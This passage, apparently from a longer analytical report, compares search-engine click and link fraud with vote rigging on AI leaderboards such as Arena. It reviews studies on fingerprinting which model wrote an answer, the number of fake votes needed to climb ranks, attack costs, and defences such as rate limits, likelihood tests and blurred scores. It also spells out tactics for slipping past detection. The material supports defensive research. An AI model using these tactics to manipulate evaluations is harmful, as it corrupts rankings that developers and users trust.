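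An advertiser can also choose to pay only for a sale or another chosen action. This protects the advertiser from worthless clicks, but the search engine and the website owner earn nothing when a genuine visitor does not buy. Fraud also remains possible, because a fraudster can fill in a form or put a product in a shopping basket if that is the chosen action. *Online Advertising Fraud* (Daswani, Mysen and colleagues, 2008) lists form submissions, downloads and purchases among the actions that criminals try to exploit because money changes hands. Actions that are more expensive to fake give better protection, and a real purchase is the most expensive.

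### Why honest clicks can mislead a search engine

Fake clicks on ordinary search results are harder to deal with, partly because even genuine clicks are poor evidence of quality. People tend to read results from the top and stop when they find something good enough, so a page gets clicks just for being near the top. A search engine that treats those clicks as proof of quality will keep the page there, where it will collect more clicks.

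Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately interpreting clickthrough data as implicit feedback*, tracked people's eyes as they used a search engine and compared their clicks with human judgments of the results. They concluded that clicks were informative but biased. On average, clicks showed fairly accurately which of two pages a searcher preferred, but they could not show how good a page was in absolute terms. For example, a searcher who skips the first two results and clicks on the third probably thinks the third looks better than the first two.

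A search engine can also adjust click counts for how many people look at each position. Suppose 1,000 people look at the first result and 300 click on it, while only 500 of them look at the second and 200 click on it. The first result has more clicks, but the second has a higher click rate among people who saw it, 40% compared with 30%. The engine can estimate how many people look at each position by swapping two neighbouring results for a random half of its users and measuring how the clicks change.

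Google ran into this problem with an early signal that compared how often it showed a link with how often people clicked it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), the signal favoured links that already ranked high. For a search such as "currency conversion", the first result might be reasonable without being better than the second. A Google engineer developed a version that accounted for a link's position.

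The time between a click and the searcher's return is ambiguous too. Eric Lehman, the engineer who described Google's click table, Navboost, testified in the antitrust case in 2023 that long visits were generally a better sign than short ones, but that the connection was fairly weak. Someone looking for a phone number may find it and return satisfied within seconds, and a visitor may spend five minutes on a tedious video.

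### Do fake clicks move search results?

Before the antitrust case, Google had long avoided confirming that it used clicks to rank pages. But in *Ranking*, a set of slides for a 2016 staff meeting, Lehman (2023) wrote that Google did not really understand documents and instead would "watch how people react to documents and memorize their responses".

Lehman told the court that Google had been vague about clicks because people could use a clear answer to manipulate its results. He added that practically everyone knew anyway, and that Google was already under attack. Google's *Ranking for Research*, a 2018 presentation for its own researchers, described attempts to manipulate search as "continuous, sophisticated, and well-funded" and told them not to discuss clicks with outsiders. The testimony and presentation are good evidence that people tried to fake clicks, but not that they succeeded.

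A small public test suggests that coordinated clicks could sometimes raise a page's ranking. In 2014 Rand Fishkin, a search marketer, asked his Twitter followers to search for "IMEC Lab" and click on a post from his blog. The post rose from seventh place to first within hours. The test had no comparison group and used a phrase that few people searched for. Fishkin's followers were also real people with ordinary browsing histories, which a botnet would have to imitate.

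That choice matters because genuine clicks dilute fake ones. A thousand fake clicks add only 0.1% to a search that has a million real ones, but they outnumber the real ones five to one if the search has only 200. Google's size therefore gives it some protection. Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* quotes the court's finding that the 13 months of data behind Navboost were equivalent to more than 17 years of data at Bing, Microsoft's search engine. But size protects rare searches much less, and it might not protect common ones from a large botnet either. At 20 clicks per computer, Clickbot.A could have produced two million clicks.

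Google has no sales data to confirm that a searcher found the right page. As the closest substitute, it pays people, through an outside company, to rate its search results. Engineers can start with a small set of results whose quality they already know and look for how users behave with good and bad ones, according to another Google presentation in Search Engine Land's *7 must-see Google Search ranking documents in antitrust trial exhibits*. Lehman testified that the ratings were Google's best single measure of search quality. Because they do not come from clicks, they could reveal that fake clicks had badly corrupted the ranking system. But one of his presentations compared about a million ratings with about 100 billion clicks, so raters will probably never see the results if a spammer lifts one page for one unusual search.

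Google has not published how often fake clicks change its rankings, and its statements about the danger also serve its legal interests. When the engineer Pandu Nayak called clicks easy to manipulate, the court was considering whether to make Google share its data with competitors. Google has since appealed, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (January 2026) reported that the company was still fighting the order to disclose data.

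## How many fake votes does it take to move a model up a leaderboard?

Outsiders cannot measure how far fake clicks move Google's results because Google keeps its click data private. But Arena has published large sets of past votes, so researchers can add fake votes to a copy, recalculate the scores and see how far a model climbs. Several teams have published such experiments since January 2025.

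They all study vote rigging, which means casting votes to move a chosen model, called the target, up or down regardless of how good its answers are. The attacker first works out which model wrote which answer, then votes for the target or against its rivals.

### Working out which model wrote an answer

The obvious way to identify a model is to ask it. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) found that many models answered "Who are you?" with their own name or their developer's. But Arena already discarded votes if an answer contained a model's name, so the researchers tried to recognise models by the words they used instead.

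An attacker on Arena chooses the prompt, so they can collect each model's answers to it in advance. For each prompt, Huang and colleagues gathered 50 answers from each of 22 models. They trained a simple classifier to separate the target model's answers from the others by how often each word appeared. Half of the answers came from the target, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Using only the length of an answer, the classifier was right about 70% of the time. Using word frequencies, it was right 92–96% of the time on ordinary English prompts, and more than 95% of the time for most models on the most revealing prompts, such as maths problems and questions in other languages. A developer promoting its own model might not need a classifier, because it could record everything the model writes and look up the answers it sees on Arena.

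Identification is harder if the attacker has not prepared for the exact prompt. Cho and Kim (2026), in *InterPol*, trained detectors on general collections of prompts and tested them on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. A detector using word counts picked out the target's answer 63–89% of the time, and one built on a small language model 89–100%. However, one of the two answers in their test always came from the target, and most arena pairs don't include the target.

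Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) had less success with a cruder method in *Leaderboard Hacking*. They took real prompts from Arena, asked the suspected model for one new answer to each, and measured how closely it resembled the answer the user had seen. For three OpenAI models, only 40–50% of the closest matches were correct, compared with 25% for random guesses. For most models with downloadable weights, they were right more than 80% of the time, because they could calculate how likely each model was to produce the exact text.

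These tests mostly used stored answers. Min and colleagues also tried a classifier on new answers from three models on Arena itself. It recognised 22 to 30 of every 30, even though it had to choose among 25 models.

Image leaderboards may be even more exposed. Their users often cannot choose the prompt but can see it, so an attacker can run it through every model and compare the pictures. Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards*, did this with 22 models and 280 prompts from a public leaderboard. Matching each picture to the model with the most similar output identified the right model 91% of the time, compared with less than 5% for random guessing.

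Arena also names the models after every vote, so voters can learn to recognise them. *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, from the bot-detection company Castle, describes an employee repeatedly asking Arena similar questions. Google's models soon stood out because they tended to open with the same word. The test was small and informal, but an attacker doesn't need to recognise every answer because they can skip any they're unsure about.

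### Voting for the target

Huang and colleagues simulated an attack on a copy of the leaderboard with 129 models and about 1.7 million past votes. They assumed that the attacker identified the target correctly 95% of the time, voted for it whenever it seemed to appear, and otherwise cast no vote. The table gives the votes for the target and the total number of battles, including those the attacker skipped.

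| Climb | Votes | Battles |
|---|---|---|
| Second to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Third to second | 903 | 60,000 |
| Fifth to fourth | 322 | 18,000 |
| Fifth to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| 129th to 79th | 1,304 | 85,000 |

Climbing one place usually took fewer than 1,000 fake votes, although the fourth-place model needed 1,236 to reach third. Models near the bottom were easier to move because they had fewer genuine votes. Fake votes can also lower a model's rank. Pushing the leader down to second place took 557 votes, but pushing the third-place model down to fourth took 3,125 because it already had more than 77,000 votes.

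The number of battles is much larger because Arena chooses the models. If all 129 models are equally likely to be chosen, each appears in about one battle in 65. At one battle a minute for eight hours a day, one person would need 429 days to complete 206,000 battles. A serious attacker would therefore need software or a large group of people.

The attacker would probably cast more than the published count of 3,127 votes. A classifier that is wrong 5% of the time would report the target in about 10,000 of the 206,000 battles where it was absent, and the attacker would then vote for another model by mistake. The published count is close to the number of battles in which the target would really appear, so it seems to leave out these mistaken votes. They would hardly weaken the attack, because they would be spread over many models. When the simulated attacker voted at random in battles without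 the target, the climb from fifth to first took 192,000 battles, slightly fewer than the original 206,000. But the mistaken votes would give Arena about four times as many false votes to detect.

Huang and colleagues estimated that attacking an arena without defences would cost about $440, which pays for the sample answers that train the classifier. They used 200 prompts, and getting 50 answers from each of 30 models cost about $2.20 per prompt. The estimate assumes that accounts and battles are almost free, which was not true on Chatbot Arena because it already had bot detection and other protections.

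### Voting on other models

An attacker who votes only when the target model appears skips nearly all the battles. Min and colleagues found a way to use the other battles too. Because Arena fits all the Bradley-Terry scores together, a vote between any two models can affect a third model's score.

Suppose the target ranks just below a rival. When the rival faces a weak model, the attacker votes for the weak model. The rival's score falls, and the target may overtake it without taking part in the battle. The weak model's score also rises, which makes the target's past wins against it count for more. The attacker now has to identify every model and calculate, for each battle, which vote would help the target most.

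In a simulation with 129 models, voting only for the target over 20,000 battles raised it by an average of four places. Voting on all the models raised it by about ten. Both figures assume that the attacker always knows which models are in the battle. (Min and colleagues call each of these battles a "vote", even if the attacker abstains. With equal chances, the target would appear in only about 310 of the 20,000, so the four places cost far fewer actual votes than the ten.)

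Min and colleagues then made the attack harder, starting with a target in 92nd place:

- When the target never appeared in a battle, votes on other models still raised it by five or six places.
- When the attacker could not identify the models in half of the battles, the gain fell to between four and six places.
- When other users cast 100,000 honest votes at the same time, the attacker lost only about one place on average.

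In the paper's most realistic test, with 25 models and about 23,000 past votes, the attacker used a real, imperfect classifier to identify models. The attack moved the target up about five places when the attacker had all the past votes, but fewer than three with only the published scores. Voting only for the target gained nearly two places, even with perfect identification. Much of the attack's advantage over this simpler method therefore depends on how much voting data the arena publishes.

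Cho and Kim also found that, in their simulations, voting against competitors reduced the number of battles needed by about 70% compared with voting only for the target.

### What changes on a larger leaderboard

Fleisig and colleagues ran a similar attack on a smaller set of just over 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. With up to 10,000 added votes, they could raise a model by as many as 20 places. Of the 55 models, 23 gained more than ten places and eight reached the top five. Gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes, or less than 2% of the total.

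They also tried voting for the target if it appeared and otherwise for the weaker model, which requires almost no calculation. This lowers the scores of strong models that may rank above the target. The largest gain fell to 15 places, but 15 models reached the top five. Both results assume that the attacker knows which models are in each battle, but their own tests did not reliably identify proprietary models. Targets with many models just above them were the easiest to move.

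The researchers repeated the attack on sets of votes from a quarter to twice the size of the original. The number of rigged votes needed for a given gain grew roughly in proportion to the size of the set. If this also holds for the Text Arena, which has 9.2 million votes, moving a model up two or three places would take up to 185,000 rigged votes, and the largest jumps would take more than 900,000. This is a long extrapolation, because the Text Arena has about 46 times as many votes as the largest set they tried, and they made their larger sets by resampling the original votes.

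The Bradley-Terry formula suggests why the relationship is roughly linear. If a model has won half of its battles against equally strong opponents, and an attacker adds 1% more battles that it always wins, its win rate rises to about 50.5%. This adds 3.4 points to its score, roughly the average gap between neighbouring models in the top twenty. The average model in the Text Arena has played about 43,000 battles, so 1% is about 430 wins. If the opponents are weaker, the attacker may need up to twice as many. If every model is equally likely to appear, an attacker would have to go through about 92,000 battles, or 1% of all the votes on the leaderboard, to find the target 430 times.

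A large leaderboard is therefore protected mainly by how long an attacker has to wait. Models ranked near a new model have less protection, because a new model with 5,000 battles needs only about 50 extra wins for the same gain. Arena may also show new models more often, which would shorten the wait.

Fewer rigged votes are needed to move a model up a smaller leaderboard. Fleisig and colleagues expect their results to apply to Arena's code and search leaderboards, which have about as many votes as the data they studied. Arena also ranks models by type of prompt. On 22 November 2026, its software and IT category had about 3.1 million votes, and the top two models were one point apart. By the same arithmetic, a second-placed model with an average number of battles would need about 40 extra wins to close that gap. Honest votes could also easily reverse such a narrow lead.

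The gap between models can matter more than the number of votes. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, searched for the smallest change that would replace the leader. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes on 64 models, adding nine well-chosen votes was enough. A leaderboard for models that interpret images had only about half as many votes, but their method could not change its leader even by adding 5% more.

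An outsider would need far more than nine battles, because Arena chooses the pairs. Sixty-four models form 2,016 possible pairs, so if each is equally likely, an attacker would wait about 2,000 battles for each appearance of a particular pair, or 18,000 for nine. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also found that putting one model ahead of another by more than the margins of error took, on average, 13 times as many changes. Readers who treat close scores as a tie are therefore harder to fool than those who look only at the ranks.

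### Has anyone rigged a real leaderboard?

Arena stated in Huang and colleagues' paper that it knew of no attempts to rig its leaderboard. Fleisig and colleagues (2026) cite no confirmed case either, and for ethical reasons they did not try the attack on a live leaderboard. The simulations show that enough votes would move a model if Arena counted them, but they cannot show whether anyone has got that many past its filters.

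An anonymous Reddit user claimed to have made money by betting on Arena's rankings in prediction markets and then rigging the votes. The post has been removed, but the comments remain. Commenters said the profit was $10,000 or $15,000. They also said Arena had replied that a simple script would not get past its defences, and that users might not notice when it filtered out their votes.

Neither side published evidence that would settle the matter, so the claim remains unproven. The favoured model might have risen without the fake votes, and the bets would still have paid off. But as one commenter pointed out, Arena described its defences in general terms and did not say that it had found and discarded these votes.

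Whether or not the story is true, bettors have a motive to cast false votes. Castle describes a bet on Polymarket, a prediction market, about which company will have the best AI model at the end of 2026. The winner is the company whose model ranks highest in the Text Arena at noon Eastern Time on 31 December. On 22 November, Google's best model was 15 points ahead of the best from any other company, Meta's Muse Wonder. Many gaps further down the leaderboard are much smaller, but a bettor would only need to keep this one closed until noon on 31 December. If Arena removed the false votes in January, the market might already have paid out.

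Something like this may have happened in music. In June 2026 a song briefly reached the top of Spotify's daily US chart while people were betting on whether the singer would have a number one that month. According to Castle, Spotify removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth, but the prediction market Kalshi had already paid the winners. Nobody has publicly shown that people who bet on the song arranged the artificial streams.

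### Fake votes and link farms

Vote rigging and link farms both rely on identities that are easy to create. An attacker on an arena needs them mainly to avoid notice, since a few votes from each of many accounts look more ordinary than thousands from one. Both attacks also exploit scores that depend on one another. A link farm's owner raises a page's ranking through links from pages that nobody would want to visit, and Min and colleagues raised a model's ranking through votes in battles in which it did not appear.

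A link farm's owner decides where every link points, whereas an attacker on an arena has to accept whatever battles come up and guess which models are in them. A thousand fake votes also have less effect as more honest votes arrive, much as fake clicks matter less on a popular search. Honest pages do not weaken a link farm in this way, because a farm of a given size gives its target the same multiple of the average PageRank however large the web is.

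Attacks on competitors are more direct on an arena than in search. Bad links harm a rival's website only if the search engine punishes the site for them, but a counted vote against a model lowers its score immediately. The vote alone also doesn't show whether it came from a rival developer, someone with a bet on the result, or a user who preferred the other answer.

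## Do the defences against fake links and clicks work against fake votes?

Arenas can copy most of the defences that search engines and advertisers developed against fake links and clicks. They also have an advantage over search engines, because an arena decides who may vote, whereas anyone can make a link. But most voters leave very little evidence of whether they are genuine. The 1.67 million Chatbot Arena votes that Huang and colleagues used in their simulations came from 477,322 users, an average of 3.5 votes each.

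### Making fake voters expensive

Link farms multiplied when domains and hosting became cheap, and search engines had no control over those prices. An arena can make its attackers pay more. Huang and colleagues give this formula for the cost of an attack:

cost = (N/m, rounded up) × price of an account + N × price of an action + cost of identification

N is the number of actions the attack requires, including battles in which the attacker doesn't vote, and m is the number of actions one account can perform before the arena blocks it. Without defences, a single account can perform every action and each costs almost nothing, so identification, which means learning to recognise the target model's answers, accounts for nearly all of the attack's $440 cost.

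Each defence raises a different part of the cost. If an arena requires users to log in, the attacker needs a separate email address, social media profile or phone number for each account. Rate limits reduce m, so the attacker needs more accounts. CAPTCHAs, which are puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for software, raise the price of each action because automated solving services charge per puzzle.

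Suppose an attacker wants to lift a model from fifth place to first, which took 206,000 battles in Huang and colleagues' simulation. The table uses illustrative figures of $1 per account, 100 battles before the arena blocks an account, and a fifth of a cent per CAPTCHA solved. The $2.20 in the last row is the researchers' own estimate.

| What the attacker pays for | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
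| Identification, using 200 prompts again and again | 200 × $2.20 | $440 |
| Accounts | 2,060 × $1 | $2,060 |
| A CAPTCHA in every battle | 206,000 × $0.002 | $412 |
| A new prompt for every battle | 206,000 × $2.20 | $453,200 |

The accounts and CAPTCHAs raise the cost from $440 to about $2,900. This might deter a prankster, but not a company that expects to profit from a higher rank. If the arena required a phone number and each account cost $5, the total would still be only about $11,000.

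A daily limit on votes is weaker than a total limit. If the arena allows each account 100 battles a day instead of 100 in total, an attacker can use the same accounts again the next day, and 69 accounts would be enough to finish the attack in 30 days. A daily limit mainly slows the attacker down, which is still a useful defence if the attacker is trying to win a bet or promote a new model.

A much lower limit would be more effective. Huang and colleagues suggest basing it on the behaviour of ordinary users, such as the median number of queries per user. If each account were limited to four battles in total, the attacker would need 51,500 accounts. But a limit at the median would also restrict almost half of honest users, including the enthusiasts whom Arena encourages to vote without limit.

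Logins are easier on honest users, because most already have an email address. But Huang and colleagues warn that people may use an arena differently if they are not anonymous. For example, they might avoid embarrassing or personal questions, and the votes would then represent a narrower range of uses.

### Rejecting repeated prompts

The defence in the table that costs the attacker most is refusing to count votes on previously used prompts. Instead of relying on 200 prepared prompts, the attacker then has to write a new one for every battle, collect sample answers from many models and train another classifier, which together account for the $2.20. According to Min and colleagues, Chatbot Arena already removed duplicate prompts in a simple way.

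The $2.20 figure is for an attacker who starts again with each prompt, but later experiments suggest this isn't necessary. Min and colleagues trained a single classifier on answers to 4,000 prompts from each of 25 models, which took a few hours on two graphics processors. It identified the right model 79% of the time on prompts it had never seen, and 77% of the time when they halved the training data.

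Cho and Kim's detector worked about as well without the prompt. When they showed it only the answers, its accuracy fell from 91% to 88% for GPT-4o and rose from 95% to 98% for Claude Sonnet 4. The detector must therefore rely mostly on habits of style that a model shows whatever the question. An attacker with such a detector pays for identification once, so rejecting repeated prompts no longer adds $2.20 to the cost of every battle. Rejecting repeated prompts also does nothing against a developer that records everything its own model writes.

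Voting against competitors also saves the attacker money, because it reduces the number of battles. In Cho and Kim's simulation of a climb from fifth place to first, it cut the battles from 45,800 to 22,200 but raised the false votes from 1,618 to 3,066. The attacker therefore needed fewer accounts but left more false votes for the arena to detect.

### Looking for voters who behave oddly

Google's click filters look for people who click far more often than usual. An arena can look for people who vote differently from everyone else. Huang and colleagues propose a likelihood test, which starts by using past votes to estimate how probable each of a user's votes would be if the user were honest. If these probabilities are p1 to pn, the test calculates:

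T = −2 × ln(p1 × p2 × … × pn)

T is larger when the votes are less probable. Any long series of votes is improbable, so the arena compares the user with many simulated honest users who cast the same number of votes. If fewer than 1% of them have a T at least as large as the user's, the arena treats the user as suspect.

As a simplified example, suppose one model in every battle is clearly stronger and honest users vote for it 70% of the time. An attacker who votes at random chooses it only half the time. After 20 votes, 10 of them for the weaker model, the arena doesn't yet flag the attacker's account, because almost 5% of honest users would vote for the weaker model at least that often. After 40 votes, 20 of them for the weaker model, the arena flags the account, because only 0.6% of honest users would do the same.

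In the cost formula, a test like this limits each account to about 40 battles. But the attacker can stop well before that. If each account casts only four votes, the arena can flag it only if all four go to the weaker model, which happens to one account in 16 with random voting. The test therefore works best when accounts are expensive enough that the attacker has to use each one many times.

An attacker can also avoid suspicion by voting like an honest user whenever the target is absent. The attacker can use the published scores to estimate how often each model should beat each other model, and vote to match. On a leaderboard with 129 models, more than 98% of the attacker's votes look normal, because the target is absent from most battles. Huang and colleagues found that an attacker who did this could easily escape the test.

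This disguise barely weakens the attack. In one of Min and colleagues' simulations, a model that started in 92nd place gained five places over 20,000 battles, whether the attacker abstained or cast normal votes in the battles where the model was absent.

Abstaining is riskier for attackers, because few honest users look at hundreds of answers without choosing one. Min and colleagues tested a rule against giving the same response repeatedly. If a user abstained 100 times in a row, the arena would ignore the user's next 200 votes. This removed 80% of the gain from an attack that voted only when the target model appeared. Fleisig and colleagues recommend stopping people from viewing many comparisons without voting. Such rules force attackers to vote more often, which gives the arena more evidence, but attackers who vote in line with the published ranking will still look normal.

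The attack that rigs votes between other models is easier to detect, because nearly all of its votes are false. Min and colleagues could detect it with the likelihood test until they mixed in some normal votes. When about 20% of the votes were normal, the test's accuracy fell to 20%, while the attack lost less than 15% of its gain in rank. A version that used only the published scores was difficult to detect even without normal votes.

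The 1% threshold also catches honest users. If all 477,322 users were honest, the test would still flag about 4,800 of them. Quietly ignoring their votes does little harm, just as Google does little harm by ignoring a few honest links. The arena can also restore the votes later, much as Google refunds advertisers for clicks it should have rejected. But honest users with unusual needs are more likely to be flagged than others. Someone who writes in a language that the leading models handle badly will often vote against them, and ignoring such people would hide a real weakness in those models.

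### Throwing out surprising votes

If an attacker spreads votes over thousands of accounts, an arena can try to judge the votes instead of the voters. Google does something similar when it ignores a suspicious link without deciding who made it. Min and colleagues tested a filter that discards a vote if the losing model had been a strong favourite. At a 70% threshold, for example, it rejects any win by a model whose predicted chance of winning was below 30%.

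The table shows how many places the target gained at different thresholds. Without a filter, the two attacks on all battles raised the target by ten and nine places, and the attack that voted only for the target raised it by five.

| Attack | Threshold 90% | Threshold 80% | Threshold 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All battles, using past votes | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| All battles, using published scores | 9 | 9 | 7 |
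| Only battles with the target | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Even the strictest filter left more than half of each gain. This is partly because it ignores battles between models less than 147 points apart, the lead that corresponds to a predicted win rate of 70% under the Bradley-Terry formula. In November 2026, only 34 points separated the top fifteen models in the Text Arena. The filter would have removed no votes from battles among them, although developers and bettors care most about these ranks.

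The filter also discards honest votes. If one model beats another 75% of the time, a threshold of 70% removes every vote for the weaker model, so the stronger one appears to win every battle. It would also be hard for a model that had improved since its early votes to climb, because the arena would reject many of the wins that showed the improvement. Clicks similarly favour pages that already rank high.

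### Choosing which voters to trust

TrustRank starts with a small set of good websites and spreads trust along their links. An arena could likewise start with voters whose judgment it has checked, but voters don't link to one another. The closest substitute is agreement, so the arena could give more weight to people who vote like the trusted group. But agreement is easier to fake than a link. A spammer has to persuade, pay or deceive the owner of a trusted site, whereas an attacker on an arena can agree with trusted voters for free in every battle that doesn't matter to the attack.

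Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, tested a way to weight voters without choosing any trusted ones beforehand. They added a reliability score for each voter, θ, to a version of the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(voter prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ × (R(A) − R(B))))

If θ is large and positive, the voter nearly always prefers the model with the higher score. If θ is zero, the voter chooses at random, and if it is negative, the voter tends to prefer the model with the lower score. The method estimates the models' scores and the voters' reliability together, which only works if most voters are honest. If most of them voted backwards, the method would reverse the ranking and treat the honest minority as unreliable.

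The researchers took 33,000 Chatbot Arena votes from 2023 and corrupted those cast by up to half of the voters. Some of these simulated bad voters reversed their choices, some always declared a tie and others voted largely at random. The method scored 90–95% at detecting them, on a standard measure that penalises both missed cheats and false accusations. Its rankings were also much more stable than those from the usual methods.

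But these bad voters behaved badly all the time. An attacker who votes normally except when the target appears would get a high reliability score, and the arena would give the false votes extra weight. The method also measures agreement rather than skill, so an expert who notices a mistake that most people overlook may lose influence. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their score captures little beyond a voter's consistency and ability to tell models apart.

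Reliability is also hard to measure when most people rarely vote. The researchers needed at least 50 votes from each person. The original data came from 13,000 IP addresses, but only 42 voters met this requirement, and they had cast 4,321 of the 33,000 votes. An arena that trusted only such people would lose 87% of its votes and depend on a few enthusiasts.

Paid or invited experts would solve this problem, but their preferences might differ from those of ordinary users. Huang and colleagues cite research in which school teachers and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rated the same kind of text very differently. Arena's appeal rests largely on the claim that its votes reflect real use, which a small panel cannot easily match. Arena's published method gives no extra weight to voters with a good reputation.

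A trusted group may be more useful for checking the public vote than for replacing it. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) proposes running a public leaderboard and a trusted one side by side and treating differences between them as a possible sign of manipulation. Google similarly uses its paid raters to check rankings that depend partly on clicks.

Such a check would find large frauds more easily than small ones. If each model had 1,000 battles on the trusted leaderboard, its score there would have a standard error of about 11 points. A 50-point boost from fake votes would stand out, but a 10-point boost would not, even though it could move a model up several places near the top. The two leaderboards might also differ without any fraud, for example because experts care more about accuracy than the public does.

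### How long can a ranking system keep its secrets?

Google keeps many details of its ranking system secret so that spammers cannot design their pages around them. This has only partly worked. Google had used its click system, Navboost, since about 2005, and the industry guessed that clicks mattered long before the antitrust trial confirmed it in 2023.

In May 2024, Rand Fishkin, the marketer who had tested coordinated clicks, and Mike King, another search specialist, published analyses of more than 2,500 pages of leaked internal Google documentation. The pages had appeared in a public code repository that March, apparently by accident. They described about 14,000 pieces of information that Google's systems could store, including counts of good and bad clicks. Google confirmed that the documents were genuine but warned that they might be outdated or incomplete.

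However, the leaked documents did not show how much weight Google gave each signal, or which ones it was still using. Spammers could see what Google might measure, but they still had to experiment to find out what worked. Google can protect a signal's exact weight more easily than it can hide the signal's existence for decades from an industry that studies search results every day, partly because it can change the weight at any time.

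The most useful thing for an arena to keep secret may be which votes it has rejected. An attacker whose account is blocked knows that something went wrong and can try another method. If the arena silently ignores the votes instead, the attacker can only watch the leaderboard, where the effect of a few hundred false votes is hard to distinguish from normal variation.

### Blurring the leaderboard

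To vote like honest users, attackers need to know what honest users prefer, and they can learn this from the leaderboard. Huang and colleagues therefore tested what would happen if an arena added a little random noise to each model's score before publishing it. They assumed that the attacker would vote according to the noisy ranking. Because the arena has both the original and the noisy scores, it can compare how likely each voter's votes would be if they came from someone following the noisy scores with how likely they would be if they came from an honest user.

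This exposed attackers whom the simpler test had missed. More noise made them easier to detect but moved models further from their true ranks. The researchers measured this damage by the average number of places a model moved.

The scores near the top are so close that even a little noise would often put models in the wrong order. Suppose two neighbouring models are three points apart and the arena adds noise with a standard deviation of 10 points to each score. The published order will be wrong about 42% of the time. Yet this noise would typically change the gap between two models by only 14 points. In an otherwise even battle, an attacker who trusted the noisy scores would choose one model 52% of the time instead of 50%. Detecting such a small difference reliably would take more than 3,000 votes from that attacker.

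Attackers could also avoid the trap. Huang and colleagues suggest giving each user a different blurred leaderboard, but an attacker with 100 accounts could average the 100 versions and remove most of the noise. Other attackers might ignore the leaderboard and ask an AI model which answer is better. The arena would also have to withhold its raw votes, because anyone could use them to calculate the true scores, but outsiders need those votes to check its work.

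### Open data and outside audits

Outsiders have good reasons to want that data. Without it, they have to trust a company that earns money from the developers it ranks. Public criticism has also led to changes. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena answered researchers who had criticised how it treated different developers. It promised clearer rules on testing unreleased models and said it would mark retired ones.

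But open data helps attackers too, and Min and colleagues' attack worked much better with the past votes than with the published scores alone. Attackers could also use a complete list of counted votes to see which of their own had got past the filters, if the list included each vote's time and the models involved.

Arena's public data is poorly suited to finding fraud. The Arena dataset used in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) gives the time, language and type of task for each vote, but has no voter IDs, even anonymous ones. Outsiders can use it to check how the scores were calculated, but they can't run a likelihood test on each voter because they don't know which votes came from the same person. The 2023 data that Liu and colleagues used did include an ID for each voter.

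An arena could publish its votes after several months, replacing each voter's identity with a random code and including rejected votes without marking them as rejected. Researchers could then look for suspicious voters and compare their results with the arena's, while attackers would learn little about the current filters. The codes would carry some privacy risk because prompts can contain personal details, but the arena could leave out the prompts and still allow this kind of audit.

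### Which defences does Arena use in 2026?

Arena publishes less about its defences than it once did. In January 2025, Huang and colleagues reported that Chatbot Arena already used rate limits, a system for detecting malicious users, and bot protection from Cloudflare, an internet security company. The site was also adding logins and Google's reCAPTCHA. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which has since been replaced, listed Sybil attacks as a concern and announced plans for statistical methods and optional logins. Optional logins do little to stop attackers, who can vote without logging in, unless the arena gives anonymous votes less weight.

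Neither Arena's current policy nor the April 2026 version, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), mentions logins, CAPTCHAs, rate limits or bot detection. Arena may still use these defences and have decided not to describe them to attackers. In November 2026, Fleisig and colleagues listed bot detection among the protections in use and presented verified logins as something that leaderboards might need to introduce.

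Arena confirms that it ignores votes cast after the models' names are revealed and still filters out statistically anomalous voters. It has not published how often this filter catches real attackers or rejects honest people. Simulations of similar tests suggest that it should stop careless attackers, but they provide little evidence that it would stop patient ones who cast mostly normal votes.

Arena has also become less open about its data. In its old policy, it promised to release every vote behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, so that others could reproduce the rankings. It now promises only "a fraction of the data", though it still says that anyone can audit the leaderboard. With that fraction, outsiders can test the method but not confirm the published scores.

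Arena also made a smaller change to its policy's description of how it chooses models for battles. In April 2026 Arena wrote that new and leading models might appear more often. By October the policy listed only adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience". An attacker could have used the earlier wording to estimate how long a target model would take to appear, but outside researchers could also have used it to check whether Arena gave some models more battles than others.

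## Can a developer gain rank by entering many models or steering the prompts?

A developer can climb a leaderboard without fake votes. It can test many versions of a model and publish only the best result, enter extra models that make its own look stronger, or encourage questions that suit its model. Checks for dishonest voters don't detect these tactics because all the votes come from real users who choose the answer they prefer.

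### Doorway pages and near-duplicate sites

Website owners used a similar method in search long before arenas existed. They created doorway pages to rank for particular searches and send visitors to a single destination. For example, a plumbing company might make 50 almost identical pages, each naming a different town, that all lead to the same booking form. Each page that ranks well takes a place that a competitor could have had.

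Google (2015) explained that doorway pages frustrate searchers because someone who dislikes one site may try the next result and land on the same site again. It announced a ranking adjustment against these pages and warned that sites with large, established sets of them might be broadly affected. Google's spam policy still prohibits doorway pages and also covers separate websites with slightly different addresses and home pages.

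Google has two other defences that don't require proof that anyone meant to cheat. When it finds several very similar pages, it shows only the most relevant. In June 2019 it also began to show no more than two results from the same site in most cases. Until then, one site could sometimes take four or five of the top ten places, according to Search Engine Land's *Google search update aims to show more diverse results*. Fortune (2019) reported that Google would make exceptions for sites with strong expertise on a topic. Search Engine Journal's *Google Announces Site Diversity Change to Search Results* pointed out that the limit changed which results Google displayed but not how it ranked them.

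An arena would struggle to copy either defence. Google can compare the text of two pages, but Hays and colleagues note that an arena may have no access to a proprietary model's inner workings, and that comparing two models' answers may take too much data or computation. A developer could also alter a copy slightly to avoid detection. Listing only each developer's best one or two models would make the leaderboard tidier but not remove the advantage, because the developer would still benefit from its luckiest entry.

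### How testing many versions raises a score

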